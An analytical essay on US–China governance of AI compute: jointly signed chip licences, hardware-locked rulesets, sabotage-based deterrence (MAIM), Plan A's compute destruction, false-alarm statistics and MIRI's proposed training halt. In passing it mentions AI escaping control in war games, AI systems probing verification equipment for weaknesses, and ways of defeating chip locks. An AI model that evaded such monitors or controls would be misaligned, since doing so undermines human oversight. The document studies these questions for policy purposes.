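A chip licence can bind a government only if it depends on someone else's approval. Suppose that the United States and China both hold signing keys. With two signatories, a licence can require either one signature or both. If one is enough, each state can license its own chips without the other's consent. A chip then stops only when both refuse to sign, which would be useful if terrorists stole it but would restrain neither government. If both signatures are required, each state can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

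The two-signature rule gives each state a veto. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use it rarely, but say that a country that had fallen behind could use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. This gives the leader a reason not to join. States could also use the veto as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI. Fearon describes a similar fear in Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

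If one state withheld its signature, the other would presumably do the same, and both would lose the use of their chips. The threat to withhold is more believable from the state that would lose less. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States might lose more than China from a joint shutdown. Castro notes that American officials have objected to Chinese control over TikTok and worried that China could remotely disable cranes and cars in the United States. Congress seems very unlikely to give Beijing a veto over American data centres.

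Staggered renewal dates could make a mutual veto more dangerous. If both countries use 30-day licences but renew them 15 days apart, either can refuse to sign the other's licences just after its own are renewed. Its chips would then run for 15 days after its rival's had stopped. Having all licences expire at the same time would remove this advantage, but one state would still have to sign first and risk getting no signature in return. The two could reduce that risk by taking turns to sign for a small share of each other's chips. If each signature covered 1%, the state that signed first would never be more than 1% behind.

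Adding other signatories creates more choices. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries each hold a key. For the table, suppose also that a state always signs for its own chips and that its rival always refuses.

| Signatures required, out of five | Neutral countries a state needs to keep its chips running | Neutral countries its rival needs to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Its rival cannot stop them |
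| 2 | One | Three |
| 3 | Two | Two |
| 4 | Three | One |
| 5 | It cannot keep them running | None |

If two, three or four signatures are required, neither state alone can license itself or shut down the other, so the neutral countries decide. If each rival also brought four loyal allies into the group, the required number of signatures would rise by four, and the neutral countries would still decide. Without neutral countries, no number of signatures would prevent both self-licensing and unilateral shutdown.

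Finding such countries would be as difficult as finding neutral inspectors. Either power could bribe or threaten a signatory much more cheaply than it could build a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a large enough majority could vote against one country's interests, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that country uses. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. If both the United States and China had one, each could again shut down the other. A state might accept majority rule if it had no idea whether it would usually be in the majority, but the two leading AI powers could probably predict whether they would be.

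In a war, signatories might be unreachable or have taken sides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has built a prototype of shared control and that designers have not settled what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond. Treating silence as refusal would let anyone who can cut a cable stop a country's chips, while treating it as consent would let a government keep its chips running by cutting the cable itself. Destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

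A state at war would also try to break the locks. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret group outside government, with perhaps a billion dollars, from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A government that openly attacked its own chips, with help from the engineers who designed them, would be a much stronger opponent, and the locks might only delay it. The signatories also might not control every new chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that a group of chip-making states require shared control in the chips they produce, but China could make chips without it at home.

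### Keeping hospitals running

A refusal to sign would do less harm if it stopped only some of a chip's work. Under a baseline ruleset, a chip whose licence had expired would fall back to a short list of permitted activities instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues compare this guaranteed minimum to a bill of rights. The list could include any work on small clusters with slow outside connections, and, on larger clusters, running particular AI models that the signatories had approved as safe. A hospital could keep reading scans during a dispute, but a company would need a current licence to train a new model.

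The guarantee would make a veto easier to accept, because no rival could use it to switch off essential services. But a government would also find it easier to carry out a threat to withhold its signature, because the other side's retaliation would no longer cause chaos at home.

If a guarantee is irrevocable, nobody can correct mistakes in it. If the signatories permanently approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, they could not withdraw their approval. They might also be unable to close a loophole in the baseline rules. Petrie and colleagues consider baseline rules very hard to build for this reason, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early devices would have them. A state that could approve models on its own could add any model to the approved list.

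Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting the training of AI systems, their later adjustment and their everyday use. They think engineers could make chips suited only to running models, though this would take significant effort. Such chips would suit a hospital well, but they could also run AI agents designing the next system. The signatories could exclude models that are good at AI research from the approved list. But those same general models now write software for banks and help doctors, so a strict list would remove much of what the guarantee was supposed to protect.

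A developer could also divide one large system into parts that each looked harmless. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a system that sends each question to one or more specialised networks. A chip that ran only one of these networks might be unable to detect the others. Splitting a system would probably make it less capable, so limits on size would still have some effect if the parties set them low enough.

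### Rules fixed in the chips

A ruleset agreement relies on rules that the parties have already built into the chips. A chip might block training above a certain number of operations unless the model had passed a safety test. Neither government would have to ask the other to stop, and neither could switch off the other's chips at will. If a state changed its mind, it couldn't alter the rules without the other signatories. It could make new chips without the restrictions, but that would take time and give its rival a chance to react. In a crisis or a war, the rules would still apply to both sides until one found a way around them.

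In practice the rules couldn't stay fixed for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes tamper-proof limits on operations, which experts would revise regularly to keep up with better training methods. Someone would have to approve each revision, which brings back the problem of who signs.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the major states sign each new set of rules, which would last perhaps three months. If the states couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the old rules to keep the chips working. With only two signatories, a majority means both, so either could let every chip lock by refusing to extend the rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in some of its data centres.

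The parties could avoid forced updates by letting owners choose whether to install new rules. Owners would accept only changes that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, and it might suit governments that began with very strict rules after a frightening accident and relaxed them as they learned more. But the governments couldn't add a restriction if a new danger appeared, or force owners to repair a fault.

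The greatest danger of a ruleset agreement is that one state will secretly defeat the restrictions while its rival's chips stay restricted. Physical tampering would probably be slow, but a software flaw might free a huge number of chips at once. If the cheating state was a signatory, it could then refuse to approve further updates and let its rival's chips lock.

Aarne and Petrie's formula shows how tempting it might be to look for such a flaw. Suppose, as before, that winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a secret way around the rules gives a 90% chance of victory. Using it is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If the rival discovers the attempt early, the two race from level positions, which is worth 0.675. If the attempt fails unnoticed, nothing changes. Looking for a flaw is therefore worthwhile unless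 the chance of discovery is at least two-thirds of the chance of success. Inspectors would struggle to make discovery that likely, because a few engineers in a closed laboratory could do the work on a handful of chips.

A verification-only agreement puts no locks on chips, so both sides can restart as soon as either detects cheating. If quick detection leaves the cheat with only a 55% chance of winning, cheating is worth about 0.74. But after the agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use their unrestricted chips for the most dangerous work. If this raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, cheating would be worth only 0.58, so both sides would be less tempted to cheat. But if a race began anyway, it would be worth only 0.525 to each side instead of 0.675.

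Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided that complying with it removed the dangers that had led to it. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage, since its rival would have no time to respond. They do not find such a world plausible at present.

Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, a compromise between the two kinds of agreement. Each government would voluntarily lock its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period, and the chips would prove this to its rival. Neither the owner nor the rival could change the rules before the period ended. If the commitments lasted a year and both sides renewed them every nine months, a state that failed to renew would give three months' notice, which is longer than the one or two months that Gan allows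 for restarting a programme.

A longer commitment gives more notice of a state's departure but binds the state for longer if its rival cheats. A state that discovered, the day after renewing, that its rival had broken its own locks would remain bound for a year, longer than most of the response windows in Gan's examples. Three-month commitments renewed every two months would free it much sooner, but a state that decided to leave would give only one month's notice.

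## How states could respond to a violation

Inspectors can find a secret project, but they have no power to stop it. Detection therefore deters a country from breaking the agreement only if that country expects its rival to respond. In Gan's main example, a country that breaks the agreement gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival does nothing, whether or not inspectors catch it, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement.

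### When a threat to restart is believable

In Gan's model, a country responds to a violation by restarting its own AI programme. Once the threat of restarting has failed to deter the violation, the government must decide whether carrying it out is still worthwhile. Gan shows that it is when the strategic value the country recovers exceeds the added cost and risk.

In the main example, full control over the technology is worth 4. Restarting development wins back half of that, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving the race, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. It loses 0.6 by developing AI rather than pausing. It loses another 0.2 because a second country in the race raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, and survival itself is worth 1. The gain exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the country is better off restarting, and its threat to do so is believable.

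A more dangerous race lowers the value recovered and increases the loss. If the other inputs stay the same, the threat stops being believable once a race carries a risk above about 53%. In Gan's own simulation, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. With that figure in the example, restarting is worth −0.2. Waiting is worth at least that much, however dangerous the rival's project is, because the worst outcome is a catastrophe plus the 0.2 lost by pausing. A follower that understood this could break out openly, and better inspection would not help.

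Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. In that simulation, the threat to answer a breakout by racing therefore becomes believable at month 6.1, and an agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. This result is awkward for anyone who wants a pause because AI is extremely dangerous, since greater danger gives both countries more to gain from an agreement but makes each less likely to believe that the other would race in response to a breakout.

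Restarting also leaves the forbidden project running and adds another one. A government that feared the technology itself, and not only its rival's lead, would want a response that stopped the rival's project.

### Milder and harsher responses

Governments have at least five options, which differ in how soon they take effect and in what they cost the country that uses them.

| Response | Time to take effect | Effect on the forbidden project | Harm to the responder | Risk of escalation |
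|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intrusive inspection | Days to weeks | None directly, but it may settle doubts | Small, unless the rival demands the same access | Low |
| Cutting off new chips | Many months | Slows its growth | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Moderate |
| Restarting development | A month or two | None, but it reduces the cheat's lead | The cost and danger of a race | High, though mainly of a faster race |
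| Sabotage | Minutes to months, after long preparation | Delays it, or stops it for a while | Retaliation against its own data centres | Moderate to high |
| Destroying compute | Minutes by remote lock, longer by force | Stops it, if all the chips are within reach | Probable loss of its own compute | High |

A demand for closer inspection is the easiest threat to believe because the state making it gives up so little by carrying it out. An inspection can also clear an innocent state. A guilty state would stall, leaving less time to respond. The parties could agree that refusing a visit for more than a few days counts as a violation, but this rule would sometimes punish a state for protecting an unrelated secret. Iraq, for example, refused visits partly to protect Saddam Hussein's life.

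Cutting off chip sales leaves the violator with every chip it already owns. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a country that stops receiving new chips would still have 55% of the compute it would have had by keeping pace for six months. By then the shortest workable window in Gan's main example is nearly over. Washington already blocks sales, which removes much of this threat, so it would have to resume them as part of an agreement to have sales to cut off. Refusing to renew operating licences would act faster because it stops existing chips, unless the violator had found a way around the locks.

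### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out a strategy based on sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, rivals will sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

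The proposed responses escalate in stages. A state first uses spies to learn what its rival is building. Blackmailed or planted employees might then tamper with training data or a model's weights, while hackers covertly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that fails, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or the power plants that supply it. The next step is missile strikes, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

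Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default, the position that the AI powers are already in. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Large data centres are also hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. States would therefore hold back without negotiating a treaty, as long as they all understood the situation.

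To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out which projects would provoke an attack and how a conflict would escalate, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They want states to prepare cyberattacks in advance, so that missiles are unnecessary, and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections that could show a rival that a project is harmless. States can therefore combine MAIM with a verified agreement and use sabotage as the penalty for breaking the agreement.

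A threat of sabotage has a clear advantage over a threat to restart, because it becomes more believable as the danger grows. When a race looks likely to end in catastrophe, a government has little reason to join it but strong reason to stop it. In Gan's harshest case, where for the first six months nobody would believe a threat to restart, a threat to sabotage the forbidden project might deter a violation instead.

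It is much less clear that the sabotage would work in time. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, took years to prepare and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. A similar delay to an AI project might be enough if the attacker used the time to catch up, but attackers cannot count on access to the right computers when they need it, and they cannot attack a secret site they haven't found. Damaging a data centre also leaves intact its engineers' knowledge and any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

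Cyberweapons also make poor deterrents because a state can't display them without making them less effective. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Moscow without this problem, but a country that showed its rival how it would break into a data centre would reveal which vulnerability to fix. A state that broke the agreement would therefore have to take the threat on trust. It would have less reason to doubt that a missile strike could work, but it might doubt that a president would attack the soil of a nuclear power over a computer program that might not yet have harmed anyone.

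An attacker would also risk retaliation, and the United States, which has the most compute, would have the most to lose if both sides began wrecking data centres. If each side has hidden malicious software in the other's machines, a burst cooling pipe could be mistaken for an attack. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi says that preparing cyberattacks on data centres is the only technical task on a list of proposed work that is not obviously a good idea. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that governments will prepare such attacks anyway, and that stating clear rules for their use is safer than saying nothing. That is probably right, but clear rules require the two sides to say which AI projects are unacceptable, which is much of what they would have to settle in a treaty.

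### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, each country would agree in advance to let its rival destroy its new data centres. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this arrangement, "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of MAIM. The important difference is that both countries would consent to it. Neither would need to break into the other's data centres, because both would have built their own to be easy to disable.

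Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Compute would keep growing while the agreement held. A country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, simply because it had more chips. If the agreement collapsed then, the race would be far more dangerous than the one it had prevented. Destroying the chips built since the agreement began would return both sides to roughly where they started.

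An agreement can collapse without anyone cheating. Kokotajlo mentions a war over Taiwan as a possible cause. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and that the treaty expired in 2026.

Plan A recommends giving each country two ways to disable or destroy the other's new AI chips. The chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. In case someone bypassed the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where Chinese forces could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Staff would probably wreck the chips before letting the other side take them, which would work equally well. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

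Canadians might not welcome the role. Kokotajlo replies that another country would accept it in return for money, a share of the data centres or the ability to see what happens inside them. A harder problem is that nobody might be able to use the system quickly enough. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piling up in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. In Plan A, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

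At that speed, a few days' delay in noticing a violation could be fatal. Kokotajlo proposes publishing data centres' research logs in real time, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public can all check them for problems. He thinks this would work much better than monthly visits from auditors who may not recognise dangerous work. But the logs are useful only if they are accurate. Forethought worries that a violator could set millions of AI systems to searching for weaknesses in the verification equipment, and proposes building every AI to refuse such work.

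Destroying the data centres might also come too late. Before breaking the agreement, a state could secretly disable the remote locks, plan to disrupt its rival's forces and prepare troops to fly in and defend the data centres. It could also copy its model and new methods to a safe place every day, so that it kept its lead even after losing the buildings. Forethought suggests keeping a country's armed forces well away from its own data centres. Sites in Mongolia or Canada would help, because Mongolia borders only China and Russia, and Canada is next to the United States but an ocean away from China, although troops could still arrive by air.

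Forethought's greatest concern is that a government would not carry out its threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Under nuclear MAD, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. If the United States broke an AI agreement, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own.

Aarne and Petrie's formula can be used to estimate how risky China would have to think a race was before it preferred to destroy both sides' chips. Suppose, as before, that winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that America's head start leaves China a 20% chance of winning if both keep their chips and a 10% chance if both lose them. Racing on is then worth 0.27 to China, and destroying the chips is worth 0.135 before counting any economic damage. China would prefer destruction only if it thought that the fast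 race carried a risk above 55%, while the slower race that followed still carried 10%. If the economic damage from losing its data centres reduced the value of destruction to China by 0.05, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

The drop from 20% to 10% is a made-up example, but China would probably end up weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both also keep some older chips in storage, where they would survive the destruction, and the United States has 80% of that stored compute to China's 8%. Destroying everything else would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. The threat is therefore more believable when the United States makes it, and it would do more to restrain China than to restrain the United States.

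The damage would extend beyond data centres, because a state that cheated could soon replace them if it still had working chip factories and robots to build more factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots within the rival's reach as well, and Forethought calculates that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against some export controls, and a president would face far greater pressure not to wreck most of the country's industry.

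Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the penalty is meant to do heavy damage to both sides, because nobody should be able to threaten a country's computers over a tariff. The critique *AI 2040* questions whether that damage alone would prevent misuse. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' chips even when nobody had broken the agreement. Beijing might also fear that an unstable American president would do the same. It is hard to see how a penalty could be damaging enough to deter misuse while states remained willing to use it against a real violation.

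War games provide some evidence that governments might shut down their AI systems in an emergency. In about 100 games run by Kokotajlo's group, players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, though this was not the usual result. They usually did so too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Players also don't suffer the economic damage that a real shutdown would cause, so they may agree to one more readily than governments would.

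Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the agreement, without waiting for a human to approve. This would make the threat more believable, but it would contradict the Shenzhen understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions. A simpler option, which Forethought also leans towards, is to stop building chips and factories at the start and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would then be less to destroy, and if the agreement collapsed, any race that followed would be slower.

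### False alarms

Automatic punishment would be especially dangerous if the evidence were often wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country attempts a breakout in a given year. Inspectors raise an alarm in 32% of breakouts, the rate that just deters cheating in Gan's main example. They also raise a false alarm in 2% of years without a breakout. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 16 alarms in the 50 years with a breakout and 19 in the 950 years without one. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 16 out of 35, or about 46%.

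The better an agreement deters breakouts, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false. If deterrence cuts the chance of a breakout from 5% to 1%, only about 14% of alarms are real. The risk of a false alarm also builds up over time. Over three years of inspections in both countries, there is an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, even if neither country ever cheats.

Under Gan's payoffs, a government should restart its programme only if it is at least 79% sure that the breakout is real. If it is real, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so restarting gains 0.4. If the alarm is false, restarting turns an agreement worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A government that is 46% sure should therefore wait. But if the rival knows that one alarm will not bring a response, a 32% chance of setting one off no longer deters it.

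It would be better to follow the first alarm with a much more searching inspection than to require a second alarm of the same kind, which would not solve this problem. Two independent alarms would make a breakout about 93% likely, but only about one breakout in ten would set off both. Suppose the inspection confirms 90% of real breakouts and wrongly condemns 5% of honest countries. There would then be a 94% chance that a country that failed both checks had cheated. A breakout would have a 29% chance of failing both, slightly too low to deter, so the first check would have to catch about 35% of breakouts instead of 32%. Both checks would also have to finish within the response window. More intrusive inspection does not punish anyone, but it is an essential step before any harsher response.

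In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A machine in charge of the response would also have had to distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. An automated response to an AI breakout would have to do the same, and nobody has yet seen what a real breakout looks like.

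### Deciding whether a violation happened

Radar stations can confirm a missile launch within minutes, but evidence of an AI breakout might be open to dispute. *AI 2040* asks how well nuclear deterrence would have worked if the only warning had come from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Even if inspectors proved that a training run took place, the two governments could still disagree about whether it was dangerous or forbidden.

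Plan A's scenario includes such a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators are alarmed. The American president telephones Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. *AI 2040* objects that an agreement should replace this sort of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. A Plan A author replied that his group had debated how much structure to include, that it would welcome a better procedure, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than no agreement. The trade comparison is less encouraging than *AI 2040* implies, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, and the body can no longer hear cases.

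Arms control has usually relied on joint commissions, in which the two sides meet privately and neither can outvote the other. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had such a commission, and it allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Both sides agreed that the radar existed but disputed its purpose. Moscow said it would track objects in space, and years of talks in the commission failed to settle the question.

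The United States kept the treaty in force but eventually refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was dismantled. The Soviet Union let members of Congress visit the unfinished site in 1987, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The patient approach worked partly because a half-built radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage.

The United States and Russia failed to resolve their dispute over the INF Treaty, which banned land-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised its suspicions about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. But it did not publicly name the missile until 2017, and it kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations. The treaty's regular inspections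 had ended in 2001, and its joint commission did not settle the dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and gave the missile's range as just under 500 kilometres, but American officials stayed away, saying that no one could tell from a parked missile how far it would fly. The United States left the treaty that August, by which time Russia had deployed the missile.

Each dispute took about six years from discovery to outcome, far longer than any response window in Gan's examples. An outside judge might be quicker, but the obvious candidates have weaknesses. IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. A panel from neutral countries could be bribed or threatened, just as neutral licence-signers could.

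The two sides could narrow the judge's task by agreeing beforehand on facts that count as violations whatever their purpose. An undeclared site with more than 1,000 AI chips would be one, and a broken seal that the owner had not reported within a day might be another. A technical body could establish such facts in days, leaving each government to decide how to respond. Deciding whether a new training method is dangerous would still require political judgment. The parties could stop the work while they argued, but a government could then halt a rival's research it disliked merely by raising a dispute. Each side would therefore need a limit on how often, and for how long, it could do this.

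## What the proposed agreements ask each side to give up

The two governments would have more to argue about if they promised more. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from a regular exchange of testing methods, with no promises, to a worldwide halt in training more capable AI.

### Safety work in parallel

The smallest proposal is "AI safety in parallel", from Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Whatever the other did, each country would make its own systems safer because that serves its own security. Officials and scientists would meet to compare notes on new threats and on how to test a model for dangerous skills, such as designing a pathogen or evading human control. Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

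American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer than Chinese researchers have. China has four years' experience requiring companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks American regulators could learn from this without copying the censorship that goes with it. Some exchanges would be delicate, because knowing how to test a model for a skill can help a developer build that skill. But if a method makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it.

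Brookings favours a similar dialogue on a short list of technical risks. The dialogue would leave out export controls, China's publication of its models' weights, and Chinese access to American models. Anthropic, for example, included no Chinese organisations when it let selected ones use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Brookings suggests the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a template, since neither president's restraint depended on the other's.

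Each side gives up very little by joining such a dialogue, and neither can cheat because neither has promised anything. The United States would give China some testing methods in return for a lower risk of a Chinese accident that spreads abroad. Each would also learn how seriously the other takes the danger, though both would go on racing to develop AI.

Safer methods could make racing more attractive. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that hurries alone gains 2, and both countries lose c if either hurries. Suppose shared methods cut c from 2.5 to 1.5. Two careful countries, each expecting 6, would then be tempted to hurry, and each would get 4.5 if both did. Two countries already hurrying would each go from 3.5 to 4.5. Sharing methods therefore looks worthwhile for the United States and China, which are already racing, but it would make it slightly harder to keep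 a later agreement to slow down.

### Plan A

80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would first declare its chips, and the whole world would then stop training new models while continuing to run existing ones. After long negotiations, training would resume under a rule called total research transparency, which would require companies to publish their models' designs, their training methods and the work done in their research data centres. Companies would keep customers' conversations private, and would withhold the weights so that nobody could strip out a model's safeguards.

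From the early 2030s, the two governments would set a ceiling on what AI systems could do and raise it together. They would pause in the middle of the decade, when AI matched the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in about 2040 if researchers had learned to make it safe. They would also limit economic growth, because unequal growth could start another arms race. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large relative to the Chinese one as it was at the start.

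Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. He called the shared research "a serious concession to China". In return, China would accept a fixed American advantage in compute and give up any hope of overtaking the United States with secret methods of its own. It would also have to open its leading companies' research to the world, a big change for the Chinese state, though perhaps a smaller one for companies that already publish their models. American companies would lose the trade secrets that help them attract investment.

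Each government would regulate its own companies, and the two would bargain over any changes to the shared rules. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay supporting the plan, describes openness as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. Everyone would see the research and could object to anything that looked dangerous. This would reveal disagreements but not resolve them. One critic argues that the plan has no voting rule because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would let other countries break a tie.

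The authors have said they would welcome a better procedure. Kokotajlo also doubts the arrangement would work like a treaty that the two sides sign before going home. He compares it to the alliance of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project. But that alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat, and Plan A would have to last more than a decade.

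Even without a voting rule, the two governments would need to agree on what happens to the ceiling when they disagree about raising it. If it stays in place until both want to raise it, the more cautious government can hold the other back indefinitely. If it rises on a timetable unless both object, the more ambitious government can ensure that it rises by not objecting. The choice between these rules could matter more to each side than the height of the first ceiling.

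### A worldwide halt

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, published a stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the proposal would allow.

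Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster couldn't easily break the ban.

Better algorithms would soon change this. MIRI's team cites an estimate that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a single chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes monitoring harder. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Companies could keep using existing models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

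The halt might last for decades. It could end once researchers had succeeded for years at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and they could admit others. If changes needed the consent of both, either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

The MIRI proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead. Its lead in research would indeed be of little use if nobody could act on it. But American companies could keep running the best existing models on most of the world's chips, while a Chinese company trying to match those models would be limited to training runs of under 10²⁴ operations. Chinese officials might conclude that the halt preserved the American lead.

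Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are trying to spread AI through the economy, not to achieve AGI. If so, China would lose less than the United States from a ban on frontier training, as long as it could get enough chips to run existing models.

MIRI's team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would still race at that level of risk, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.08 and an agreement gives it 1. But the example treats extinction as no worse than defeat. If extinction is worse than defeat by an amount K, racing is worth 1.08 − 0.1K, which is below 1 when K is more than 0.8. A leader would therefore choose the agreement if it thought going from defeat to extinction was more than four-fifths as bad as going from agreement to defeat. Most governments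 that believed the risk was 10% would probably think extinction was at least that much worse.

Hidden chips would be a greater problem for the halt than for Plan A. The 69,000 Chinese chips that Plan A's count might miss could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours. One such run wouldn't be a disaster, since companies have already trained much larger models. Plan A predicts that open projects would stay ahead of a hidden one because they would have far more compute and keep advancing. Under a halt, only a hidden project would be advancing, so it could eventually overtake everyone. MIRI's team admits that leaders might one day have to weigh this danger against the danger of ending the agreement.

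| | Parallel safety work | Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | It costs very little | China catches up, the United States keeps more compute, and both avoid an uncontrolled race | Both avoid a serious risk of extinction, if they believe in it |
| Detection | None | Chip tracing, monitored data centres and published research | Chip tracing, inspectors, interviews and intelligence |
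| What the rival sees | Selected testing methods | Nearly all frontier research | How chips are used and what researchers are working on |
| Hardware both must trust | None | Monitoring equipment and remote locks | Little at first, with devices on the chips later |
| Response to a violation | None | Destroying the chips built since the agreement | Sanctions, then disrupting the project |

### Dividing the gains

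In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that two countries can fear the same disaster and still have no deal that both would accept. Plan A would appeal to Beijing because it offers American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections wouldn't help, because they don't change who gains.

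Aarne and Petrie's formula can show when Friedman is right. In the earlier example, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard, so an agreement worth 2 in total leaves 0.65 to bargain over. But suppose American leaders think they have an 80% chance of winning and Chinese leaders think they have a 70% chance. China then expects 0.945 from racing, so the two sides together want slightly more than the 2 available. No division would satisfy both, even though the agreement would leave at least one of them better off than it expects.

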